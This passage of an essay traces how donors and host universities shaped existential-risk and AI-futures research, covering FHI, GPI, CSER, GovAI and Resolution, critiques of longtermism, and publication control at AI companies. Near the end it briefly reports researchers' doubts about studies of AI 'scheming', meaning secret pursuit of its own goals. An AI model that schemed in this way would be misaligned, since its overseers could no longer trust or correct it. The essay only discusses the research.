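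Even a slight fear of losing funding could discourage criticism. If a director sees a 1% chance that a paper will cost the institute a £10 million renewal, the expected loss is £100,000, more than a junior researcher's yearly salary. Most of the loss would fall on colleagues who had no part in the paper. Senior scholars could therefore advise against publication out of loyalty to their staff, even if they thought retaliation very unlikely.

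### The grantmakers' replies

Several people who controlled grants replied to Cremer and Kemp in the same discussion. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said it pained him that they had lost time because people discouraged publication. He offered to fund or otherwise support detailed critical work on effective altruism, longtermism, or the practical conclusions people draw from either. He invited proposals by email and said he would try to consider them by the end of January.

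Nick Beckstead, by then head of the FTX Foundation, wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the pair or their institutions in any of his funding decisions, and that he was saying so publicly to reassure others. In another reply, someone evidently at Open Philanthropy agreed with him and added that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, a group of funds that passes on donations to effective altruist projects, said that EA Funds was also interested in paying for critiques.

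These were clear statements from people who could have punished critics, and they would have made later retaliation embarrassing. But they came after publication, when the paper was already attracting attention and a supportive comment carried little risk. Two of the assurances also soon stopped mattering in practice, since MacAskill and Beckstead both left the FTX Future Fund when FTX collapsed, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced. Nobody can know how the fund would have treated its critics over a decade.

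Funders could also pay for criticism without acting on it. In their post, Cremer and Kemp asked effective altruists to break up the big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and make funding decisions transparent. Commenters wondered how anyone could break up a private foundation whose donors were free to give their money as they liked. In her essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), written after FTX's collapse, Cremer recalled warning in May 2022 that the movement had a "great hunger for and blindness to power". Writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, she said it was annoying that MacAskill had admitted only after the collapse that he had been wrong to give certain safeguards a low priority, but that it would be ridiculous to blame him alone.

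The discussion raised the harder question of whether a funder may ever hold a critic's conclusions against them. One participant argued that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their grants. Another pointed out that an animal rights foundation can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals. Others replied that a funder may choose the subject of research but should judge the work by its quality. This distinction is difficult to apply when reviewers share the assumptions a critic is attacking, because they may simply find the critic's argument weak.

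### Kemp's later work at Cambridge

There is little sign that Kemp suffered for the paper, although senior scholars had seen a risk to both critics and their institutions. CSER included the revised paper in its own anthology in 2024, and the chapter still has the note on donors, including those who fund CSER. Kemp also continued to publish from CSER. In 2022 he led *Climate Endgame*, a paper in *PNAS* that called for more research on the worst outcomes of climate change, and in 2025 he published *Goliath's Curse*, a book on the collapse of societies.

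This is better evidence about Cambridge and CSER's own donors than about Open Philanthropy. During the 2021 discussion, someone about to start work at the foundation noted that CSER did not appear in its grants database, so the foundation had no grant to cut. A better test is the critical review by Jehn and colleagues, which Kemp co-wrote with Open Philanthropy's support. The foundation may have been backing the project's other members, but Kemp's involvement did not prevent the funding.

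Cremer's own career cannot be used as a test in the same way. FHI was under a hiring freeze when the paper came out and closed in 2024, so it could hardly have rewarded her with a long-term post or punished her by withholding one.

### Thorstad's papers at the Global Priorities Institute

GPI provides the strongest evidence that dependence on donors did not suppress criticism. Open Philanthropy was its main funder, yet David Thorstad, a philosopher at GPI, argued against the reasoning behind much of the foundation's giving.

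In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad questions whether reducing existential risk has enormous value. Many people who work on the subject believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is therefore extraordinarily important. Thorstad shows that in a simple model the first belief undermines the second. Suppose that every century is equally valuable, that each one carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is then

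(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that to 5 centuries. If the risk is 1%, the same action raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, which is valuable but far from astronomical. A higher risk gives people more to prevent now, but it also shortens the future they are trying to save, and the two effects cancel out.

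A longtermist can escape this result by assuming that humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls sharply. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gains 1,000 more centuries on average, so removing the 20% risk gains 200. Thorstad accepts that this assumption would restore the large numbers, but he argues that the usual reasons for expecting such a fall, such as the hope that settling other planets will make humanity safe, are too weak to support those numbers.

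His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes the claim that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving itself, so that its intelligence would grow faster and faster until it far exceeded that of humans. Thorstad replies that good ideas tend to become harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest step, and that computing power and energy are limited. Any of these could slow the growth even if machines did all the research. He also concludes that the arguments for the hypothesis by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers do not justify so strong a claim.

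GPI published both papers. The first argument appeared as a working paper in 2022, under an earlier title, and Open Philanthropy funded the institute twice more in 2023. Some longtermists thought little of Thorstad's work. A forum user who knew him well wrote that others had refuted his important arguments before he made them, and cited donations to asteroid detection as spending that clearly benefits the distant future. This was ordinary academic disagreement, and nobody suggested that GPI should lose funding over it.

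However, Thorstad was an easier critic for a donor to accept than Cremer and Kemp. He was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that the value of the future is the sum of the good in it, and he objected to his opponents' inferences. He did not say in these papers that the donors had too much power. GPI also had more use for him than an institute founded to spread a particular policy would have had, because it wanted the respect of academic philosophers and publishing serious objections to longtermism helped it win that respect.

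### Later signs of reward and punishment

Effective altruists did reward some criticism. In 2022 the forum hosted a contest with $100,000 in prizes for critical work on the movement's ideas and projects. In January 2023, however, a group of members published a long critique, *Doing EA Better*, under a pseudonym. They argued that the movement welcomed limited corrections much more than challenges to its basic assumptions or its distribution of power. A researcher who had criticised the charity evaluator GiveWell disputed this and asked which other critics had suffered serious consequences. The group answered that someone with an established name could say things that a junior member could not, and that examples were scarce because fear kept people from publishing.

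Open Philanthropy's main donors have withdrawn funding from people whose outlook they disliked, though the best-known case does not involve a university centre. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding much of the rationalist community around LessWrong. In an argument on the forum, one side said that a community that wanted to act freely should look for donors who shared its ideology. The other replied that it only wanted the foundation to judge the community by its effect on AI risk. The dispute was mostly about values and reputation, so it does not show that anyone lost a grant for publishing a critique. A cautious centre director could still have learned that agreeing with donors about the importance of AI risk was not enough to keep their funding.

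A penalty for criticism would usually be invisible. Open Philanthropy's staff have explained that it turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across and that most outside guesses about its reasons are wrong. Critics therefore cannot tell whether their criticism led to a rejection or a smaller grant. In another forum discussion, someone complained about how Open Philanthropy had supposedly treated a project but would not name the project, for fear of harming its chances of a grant. They later added that they had partly misunderstood what had happened. Even so, the fear had limited what they were willing to say.

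### Papers that nobody wrote

Thorstad's and Kemp's records make a general ban on criticism very unlikely. No donor to the centres is known to have had anything like the control over publication that an AI company has over its employees' research. But a list of published critiques cannot show how many others people abandoned. Readers would see ten critiques if twenty researchers considered writing one and fear stopped half of them, or if only ten considered it and all went ahead.

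Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that critical papers went unwritten. They say that many effective altruists privately thanked them for writing something those people would not have dared to write themselves, and that some had reached similar conclusions but did not want to be associated with them. Cremer and Kemp also considered publishing anonymously. There is no way to count these people or to learn whether they feared for their grants, friendships or reputations, which are closely connected in a small community.

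Donors' influence may also have made criticism slower and more difficult without stopping it. Cremer and Kemp believed reviewers held their paper to a far higher standard of proof than orthodox work. Some of the paper's 28 versions presumably improved it, as its acknowledgements suggest. But the prospect of so much revision might reasonably have led a researcher on a two-year contract to choose an easier subject.

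An anonymous survey could test this by asking researchers which projects they had dropped and why, then comparing the answers of those who depended on one foundation with those of researchers in permanent university posts. Former staff of FHI and GPI would be good people to ask, since both institutes have closed and no longer have grants to renew.

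## What survived when money or the host university withdrew

FHI and GPI have closed, and CFI's founding grant has reached the end of its ten-year term. These endings help show how far research topics depended on particular centres and donors. If people keep working on a topic after its centre has closed or its grant has run out, the topic no longer needs that centre or grant. It may still have needed them at the start, since field-building donors hope that others will later fund the work they begin. If a host university withdraws but the donor stays, the researchers may take the donor's money elsewhere.

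FHI went through a mild withdrawal of funding early on. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school's direct funding ended in 2012, although the school paid for the FutureTech programme until 2014. FHI's work on AI grew in the following years, so it did not depend on the founding donor, though FHI soon found new ones.

### Oxford's freeze on FHI

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the faculty made only occasional exceptions to the hiring freeze, after negotiation. FHI's contracts were short, so it shrank quickly. It had about 40 staff at its peak, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size.

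The university's rules had already blocked at least one project that a donor wanted to fund. Jan Kulveit, who had led a team at FHI that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, wanted to produce longer-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money was for outside software engineers.

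FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The foundation was FHI's largest funder but could not change the terms on which the institute operated. From 2020, the faculty had more control over FHI's size than any donor.

Senior staff at the Future of Humanity Institute considered several ways to resolve its difficulties: handing its management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because the staff valued their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

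### Competing explanations for the closure

The faculty has never published its reasons. A university spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that Oxford had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution. Oxford sent Ough a similar statement, adding that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI.

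FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that the funder and the university had both approved. FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. He also says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. It put too little effort into university politics, made several serious mistakes in its dealings with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure that no longer suited its size. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he ran CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021, he wrote a letter to Bostrom criticising him for delegating badly and putting his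 own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back administratively by about a year. These critics wanted the institute to succeed, so their accounts are more credible than a rival's would be.

Press accounts also mentioned two scandals. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* cited a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996, and the institute's links to effective altruism and, through that movement, to Sam Bankman-Fried. In the email, Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published it with an apology in January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology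 was sincere.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, written by a critic of transhumanism, suggests that Bankman-Fried's disgrace may have affected Oxford's attitude. FHI's staff had been hopeful about his money. Ough says that people from FHI and its neighbours travelled back and forth to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022, while Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy there. Ough reports that Bankman-Fried's downfall harmed FHI's reputation, but he does not mention a lost grant.

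The freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's companies failed and more than two years before the email became public, so neither scandal can have started it. Either could have influenced the later decision to end the contracts. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played a part and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, though a university has reason to prefer an administrative explanation.

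Oxford does not seem to have objected to research on the future of AI, but the faculty that housed FHI was unwilling to keep the institute's staff or way of working. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff, more emphasis on classical philosophy and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI.

### The governance team leaves with its funders

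FHI's largest team, its governance researchers, left in 2021, three years before the closure. Sandberg says they went independent to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI said at the time that it was leaving because its director, Allan Dafoe, had an opportunity to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind and the university said he could not hold both posts. The accounts are compatible, but GovAI had a reason to be polite because it was still leaving Oxford, and Sandberg had a grievance and was writing after the closure.

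GovAI became a nonprofit when it left Oxford. It said that its mission would stay the same and its core research would change little, but that the more flexible structure would let it do more field-building. Oxford seems to have limited how much the team could do, and how fast, rather than what it studied. If the university had been deciding what the team studied, one would expect the research to have changed more after the move.

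The donors did not change much either. In a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Jaan Tallinn and several other funders. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reports that Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million by July 2022, compared with more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. On these figures, about four-fifths of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had been FHI's largest funder.

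Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity, also replaced some of what the university had provided. According to GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, Effective Ventures sponsored GovAI and had formal authority over it while it became a registered charity. GovAI therefore shows that research on AI governance could survive without a university, but not that it could survive without Open Philanthropy.

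### GPI closes without giving a reason

In November 2024 Ough pointed to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a comparable organisation that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as "more academically legible" than FHI. GPI closed too, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason. It said that a community of interested researchers would continue many parts of its work, and it left its research agendas online for them.

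GPI may have closed because Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding it, because the faculty did not want to extend it, or because its staff chose to leave. The last grants to GPI that Open Philanthropy lists date from October 2023 and were for operational costs. The faculty had just closed FHI, but there is no published evidence that it froze GPI's hiring or fundraising. Publishing in leading philosophy journals, as FHI's critics in the faculty would have liked, was not enough to keep GPI open.

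GPI's closure also removed the most obvious place at Oxford to pursue FHI's more philosophical questions. By 2025 William MacAskill, formerly of GPI, was working with Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse, both formerly of FHI, at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no university affiliation. Forethought concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI, a much narrower subject than either institute covered.

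### CFI and CSER inside a larger institute

In November 2023, the University of Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and a newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in one institute, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. All three were still there in summer 2026. The institute also runs master's and doctoral programmes, whereas FHI did not require its researchers to teach. Having students may make a centre harder to close, because the university has to provide the courses it promised them.

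By Price's dates, CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant should have run out around October 2026. The University of Cambridge names no successor to the grant on its pages about the centre, and it is still seeking donors and company partners. It describes research on subjects including feminist AI, automated warfare, consciousness, and AI's implications for democracy and the natural environment. It lists Imperial College London and Berkeley as CFI's partners but no longer mentions Oxford, presumably because FHI was a large part of the Oxford branch.

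It is too early to tell which of these subjects depended on the Leverhulme money. The trust let the centre choose its own topics, whereas a company or a donor with a particular interest may pay for only one of them. If the centre still lists both feminist AI and the study of consciousness among its subjects in three years, that will be better evidence that they did not depend on the grant than the centre's survival in its first few months without it.

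### Where the topics went

In 2019 FHI staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many foresaw trouble with the university. Another concern, which received ten votes to the top entry's fifteen, was that too much research stayed in private documents that few people would see. Any such work was especially vulnerable when the institute closed, because outsiders could not continue research they did not know about.

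The published topics fared very differently from one another.

| Topic | Main home after the closures | Does it still need the centres' donors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI companies, with some work in universities and nonprofits | Not for the companies' own research |
| AI governance | Nonprofits, with some work in companies and governments | Largely, in GovAI's case |
| Digital minds | Universities, but with no large centre at Oxford | Unclear |
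| Population ethics and decision theory | Philosophy and economics departments | Less than the AI topics do |
| Human enhancement | Practical ethics | No |
| Whole brain emulation | Neuroscience | No |
| The far future of civilisations | A few individuals | It never had much of their money |

#### AI safety

When it closed, the Future of Humanity Institute claimed that AI companies, governments, nonprofits and specialised academic centres had taken up topics that once barely survived in a single philosophy department. The institute was assessing its own legacy, but the careers of its former staff support the claim. Ough estimates that dozens of them work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies.

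One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, helped create it after they left. According to Ough, every major language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Companies use the method because it makes their products better as well as safer, so they would keep paying for it even if every philanthropic donor withdrew.

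Expert surveys, a smaller line of research, also outlived their host's support. FHI had begun surveying experts about the future of AI by 2011, and Katja Grace led a much-cited survey in 2017. Follow-up surveys appeared in 2022 and 2023, during FHI's freeze. By then Grace had started AI Impacts, a project that collects such forecasts. Surveys are easy to move between institutions because anyone with the questions and a list of researchers can repeat them.

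Some AI safety research stayed in universities. CHAI is still at Berkeley, and Strauss and colleagues found hundreds of papers on AI safety and reliability from American universities. Universities and donors were almost the only employers of safety researchers when FHI hired its first, but these researchers now have other employers too.

#### AI governance

Sandberg describes a worldwide network of think tanks and research institutes, besides GovAI, that now work on AI governance. DeepMind wanted Dafoe in a senior role, which suggests that companies value this expertise. Governments have also taken an interest, and several of FHI's junior researchers were seconded to government to advise on technology policy.

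This is good evidence that the topic has spread. It doesn't show that the topic is independent of its funders, because a think tank has no product to sell and needs someone to pay for it. GovAI is the only one of FHI's successors with a public breakdown of its early funding by donor, which shows that it depended heavily on one foundation.

#### Digital minds

Research on digital minds had already survived the closure of one centre, FHI, in 2024. Robert Long had led FHI's programme on the subject, and in 2023 he and Patrick Butlin were among the researchers who proposed using the leading theories in neuroscience to test AI systems for signs of consciousness. Butlin later joined GPI. He and Long continued to work together, and in 2024 they co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* with the philosophers Jonathan Birch and David Chalmers and several others.

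GPI's closure is a harder test, and its effects are not yet clear. Most of GPI's papers on the subject appeared in 2024 and 2025, while it was still paying some of their authors. Researchers also study the subject at other academic institutions, including CFI, and many of the co-authors never worked at either Oxford institute. So far there is less evidence of a separate source of funding like the one companies provide for AI safety.

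#### Questions that stayed academic

Much of GPI's research belongs to established debates in philosophy. GPI's closing list includes 67 papers on future generations and decision theory. Fourteen of these have no author from the institute's staff or affiliates, and some of the fourteen appeared in leading journals such as *Mind* and *Noûs*. A philosopher with a permanent job can continue this work with almost no extra funding.

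The other four-fifths involved GPI employees or affiliates, so the number of papers may well fall. But the institute also trained people who could carry its questions into other departments. Fourteen of its predoctoral economists went on to places including Chicago, Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Nobody has yet reported how many of them still study the long-term future, and economics departments will also reward them for work on many other subjects.

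#### Topics that shrank

FHI's work on human enhancement shrank long before the university intervened. The most recent paper under that heading in FHI's closing list is from 2014. Sandberg says there was still great academic and public interest in the subject when FHI stopped prioritising it in about 2010. He continued to work on it with colleagues at the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where they studied drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic attachment. Research on enhancement could continue without FHI because the subject already had a place in bioethics.

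Technical research on whole brain emulation has grown with little help from the centres' main donors, though the topic's share of AI futures research has remained small. FHI published a technical roadmap in 2008 and a few papers on feasibility, ethics and safety in 2013 and 2014, but never built a large team. Meanwhile, neuroscientists and microscope makers improved the techniques for mapping the connections in brains. In 2023 FHI and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in new technologies, held a second workshop in Oxford, sixteen years after the first. Sandberg, an enthusiast, believes that many of the hopes of 2007 are now "practical reality", but scanning a brain is a long way from running a working copy of one.

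Research on the far future of civilisations depends on fewer people than any of the other topics. Sandberg had started a programme on it at FHI, and Ord wrote about which parts of the universe people could ever reach. Sandberg planned to publish most of his results in a very long book, *Grand Futures*, which was still unpublished when FHI closed. He took the project to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm. One determined author can keep such a subject going, but it has no obvious industry, university department or large donor to support a second generation of researchers.

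### Funding, tractability and progress in AI

Progress in AI best explains the companies' interest in safety. A company that sells an AI system has to make it follow instructions, which gave safety researchers an employer that researchers studying alien civilisations never had. Safety was also easier to make progress on, because Leike and Christiano could test their ideas on real systems, whereas nobody can run an experiment on a civilisation billions of years in the future.

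Tractability alone did not draw the centres to a subject. Brain emulation became more tractable between 2007 and 2023, but the centres did not move towards it. By then AI seemed likely to transform society much sooner, and donors were offering large sums for work on it. FHI had likewise dropped human enhancement for subjects it thought more urgent.

Funding best explains what happened to AI governance. Donors paid the governance team's salaries when it left Oxford, so the team could leave together, while most of FHI's other researchers scattered across different employers. Progress in AI also gave the team more to study. The two causes are connected, since Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority partly because it thought very powerful systems might arrive within a few decades.

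Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have developed AI governance and considered whether machines might be conscious, but later and with fewer experts. This informed guess from a sympathetic observer is more persuasive for problems that became hard to ignore once capable AI systems existed than for the form governance research took. In that case, a team trained at one Oxford institute moved almost intact into a nonprofit and kept its largest donor.

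## How universities, nonprofits and AI companies reward different research

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI now work mainly for universities, nonprofits and the companies that build the systems, and each kind of employer rewards different work. A donor who funds a subject at a nonprofit instead of a university may therefore get different research without asking for it, and some of what looks like the donor's influence may come from the employer.

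| | University | Nonprofit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns promotion or renewal | Respected publications and, in Britain, effects outside academia | A donor's belief that the work reduces risk | Value to the business |
| Who can get a job | Mostly people with the host department's qualifications | Anyone the managers trust and can afford | Anyone the company wants, often at very high pay |
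| How fast results must appear | Months or years | Days or months | In time for the company's own decisions |
| Models and computing power | Usually scarce | As much as donors will pay for, with closed models by permission | The most, though not for every employee |
| Who can stop publication | Rarely anyone, though reviewers can cause delays | The nonprofit's managers | The company |

### What counts as success

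Academics win permanent posts mainly by publishing work that others in their discipline respect. Adrian Currie, a philosopher who worked at CSER, argued in 2018 that the incentives in most sciences are poorly suited to the kind of creativity that existential risk research needs.

British universities also gain from influence outside academia. Every few years, panels grade their research subject by subject in the Research Excellence Framework, and the grades help determine how much public money each university receives. In 2021, a quarter of the overall grade was for "impact", meaning effects on policy, the economy or society. Universities claim impact through short case studies, backed by evidence such as testimonials.

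The University of Cambridge submitted one of these about CSER, under philosophy. Its most detailed claim concerns the all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal body with members from several parties. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, and her co-authors recommended such a group in a 2018 paper. CSER's researchers created it with MPs and peers, hosted its secretariat for the first year and later advised on a draft bill. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without CSER's research. A coordinator has reason to be generous to the centre, but CSER's part in running the group makes the claim believable.

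CSER's chair, Partha Dasgupta, co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and afterwards urged the Pope to speak about climate change. According to Cambridge, the resulting report partly informed the papal encyclical on the environment a year later. CSER had only one employee in 2014, so any influence probably came more from Dasgupta's standing as an economist than from the centre.

Cambridge also credits CSER with changing how OpenAI published its research. In 2018 CSER, FHI and other organisations produced *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI. It suggested that researchers might sometimes need to assess a result's risks before publishing it. OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results early in 2019, and Cambridge presents this as a response to the recommendation. But OpenAI's staff had helped to write the report,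 so the company may already have been inclined to delay publication.

The claim most relevant to donors is that CSER advised "philanthropic funders" on emerging areas of risk research. Cambridge names three organisations that CSER influenced, none of which is strong evidence for it:

- **The Future of Life Institute** makes grants, but Jaan Tallinn helped to found both it and CSER, and the supporting testimonial came from the institute's own president.
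- **The Nuclear Threat Initiative** worked on biosecurity with another Cambridge group, and CSER's researchers contributed.
- **The Global Challenges Foundation** commissioned two reports from CSER in 2019, on how governments and international bodies manage global catastrophic risks.

Cambridge's case study shows that CSER was in contact with funders, but it does not identify a grant that any of them made, refused or changed because of the centre's advice. It is therefore weak evidence that CSER altered their priorities. The assessment also gave Cambridge a reason to emphasise its influence over donors, whereas a centre accused of depending on donors would have a reason to emphasise its distance from them.

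The assessment may have affected CSER's work as well as Cambridge's description of it. British panels had counted impact since 2014, when the centre was barely two years old. Cambridge could earn public money from policy work, which could explain CSER's interest in Parliament and the United Nations even without any influence from donors. The choice of panel also affected how Cambridge presented the work. It told the philosophy panel that research by CSER's philosophers had made all the claimed impact possible, including the Vatican workshop that an economist had organised.

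Nonprofits answer to donors rather than to such a panel. Their staff must persuade a donor that their work makes a catastrophe less likely, which nobody can measure directly. This can leave researchers freer to report failure. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, from Resolution, a new AI alignment nonprofit, promises either faster progress or evidence of why alignment is hard. The second outcome would be less help to a doctoral student looking for a job.

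In a company, safety research has to be worth its cost to the business. The most revealing interviews on this are in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds much of the nonprofit sector that the article discusses. The article criticises that sector harshly despite this, which makes the criticism more persuasive. Its criticism of the companies deserves a little more caution.

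Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company had room for research with no obvious commercial use, even as its business side grew. He thought it would probably be harder now to stay insulated from commercial concerns.

### Disciplines and acquaintances

FHI struggled to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, which shows how a host department's standards can limit recruitment. Those standards have a purpose, since philosophers are better at judging candidates in philosophy than in engineering, but they don't suit an institute trying to hire both philosophers and engineers.

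Nonprofits can ignore academic credentials, but they may narrow the field by recruiting from their existing networks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently selected applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and of other organisations linked to effective altruism. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies.

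University departments tend to exclude people from other disciplines, and nonprofits tend to exclude people from outside their social circles. The Future of Humanity Institute did some of both. The literary scholars at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence would struggle to find equivalent jobs in a computer science department or an alignment nonprofit.

Pay also affects who applies. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral student's stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but cannot match the shares companies offer. One of its founders, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI alignment.

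Some universities are trying to compete. *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a notice from the European AI research network ELLIS, advertises up to 12 fellowships at the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London run together. The posts pay up to £84,663 and come with "full academic freedom" and substantial computing power. The lab's founders created it by merging their research groups, which suggests that universities can reorganise quickly when senior academics want them to.

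### Three hundred and eight emails, or six weeks

Releasing one small grant at FHI took 308 emails, which became a joke unit of work called "the Oxford". The anecdote comes from an institute that had fallen out with its faculty, and this grant may have been unusually troublesome.

Nonprofits can move much faster. Resolution says six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient Giving and confirmation of a $160 million grant, which it announced in July 2026. Of this, $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on how well the organisation's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

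FHI's largest grant, awarded by the same foundation in 2018, was worth up to £13.4 million (roughly $17.5 million). Resolution's grant is about nine times as large, and its base sum alone is about six times as large, without adjusting for inflation. Part of each award depended on recruitment. The foundation firmly committed less than half of the maximum to FHI, compared with about two-thirds to Resolution.

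The difference in size is partly due to the cost of the research. FHI's philosophers needed salaries and an office, whereas Resolution wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work, which means paying for a lot of computing. It also plans to give some of the money to other alignment researchers.

The Faculty of Philosophy's hiring freeze left much of FHI's award unspent, whereas Resolution has no host institution that could freeze its hiring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a blog post that carried one of Resolution's job advertisements, Resolution was approaching 30 staff after its first couple of months, partly through a merger with Timaeus, the nonprofit where Murfet was head of research. It hopes to have between 40 and 80 within two years, while FHI took more than a decade to reach its peak of about 40.

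Resolution is independent of any university but, at least at first, depends entirely on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. The published conditions of the grant concern staff and computing and do not require the researchers to reach a particular conclusion. The founders chose their subject before the grant. Several came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where they had run a £30 million alignment research programme. As with FHI and CHAI, the foundation mostly expanded a programme that the researchers already wanted to pursue.

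Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures. It says that it directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and had already more than doubled that amount in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This spreads the financial risk, but applicants still have to convince the same grantmakers.

Resolution hopes to find other donors too. It thinks that AI safety nonprofits in general may soon receive large sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. This money would reduce the sector's reliance on Coefficient Giving, but it would also make funding for AI safety research depend on the value of AI companies.

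Speed also has drawbacks for the quality of research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Many safety researchers post their results online instead. Transformer also reported that some specialists in language processing are frustrated that newcomers to AI safety do not engage with mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods.

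Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They worry that people who already fear scheming may see it in ambiguous evidence. Conventional peer review would not necessarily catch this mistake, but it makes it more likely that someone outside the community will read the work.

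### Computing power and access to models

Less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of specialised chips, which a university could afford. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

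Most safety research does not require training a leading model from scratch, but some of it needs close access to one. Researchers need earlier versions of a model to study how it changed during training, and they need to see more than its answers to study its internal calculations. The developers of closed models decide which outsiders get this access. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers therefore feel they must work in industry. However, some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

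Universities have less computing power than large technology companies, which can influence the questions they choose to study. In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced up to £60 million for BOLD and another new lab, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London. SOFAIR will look for kinds of AI that run on widely available hardware, and BOLD will look for systems that learn without vast computing centres. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, said that Britain could not win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies.

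### Who can stop publication

An academic journal can reject a paper, but the author can usually send it elsewhere or post it online. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that colleagues worried about donors had tried to stop their critique of the field, but the pair still published it.

AI companies control research much more directly. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI became stricter about what their staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to sell more products. A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than quality.

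This person also said that the reviews affected work nobody had yet begun. Researchers who expected to have trouble publishing a result would ask themselves, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" Cremer and Kemp's colleagues anticipated donors' reactions in the same way. But university researchers are guessing what a foundation might do, whereas OpenAI staff, by this account, had seen the reviewers at work.

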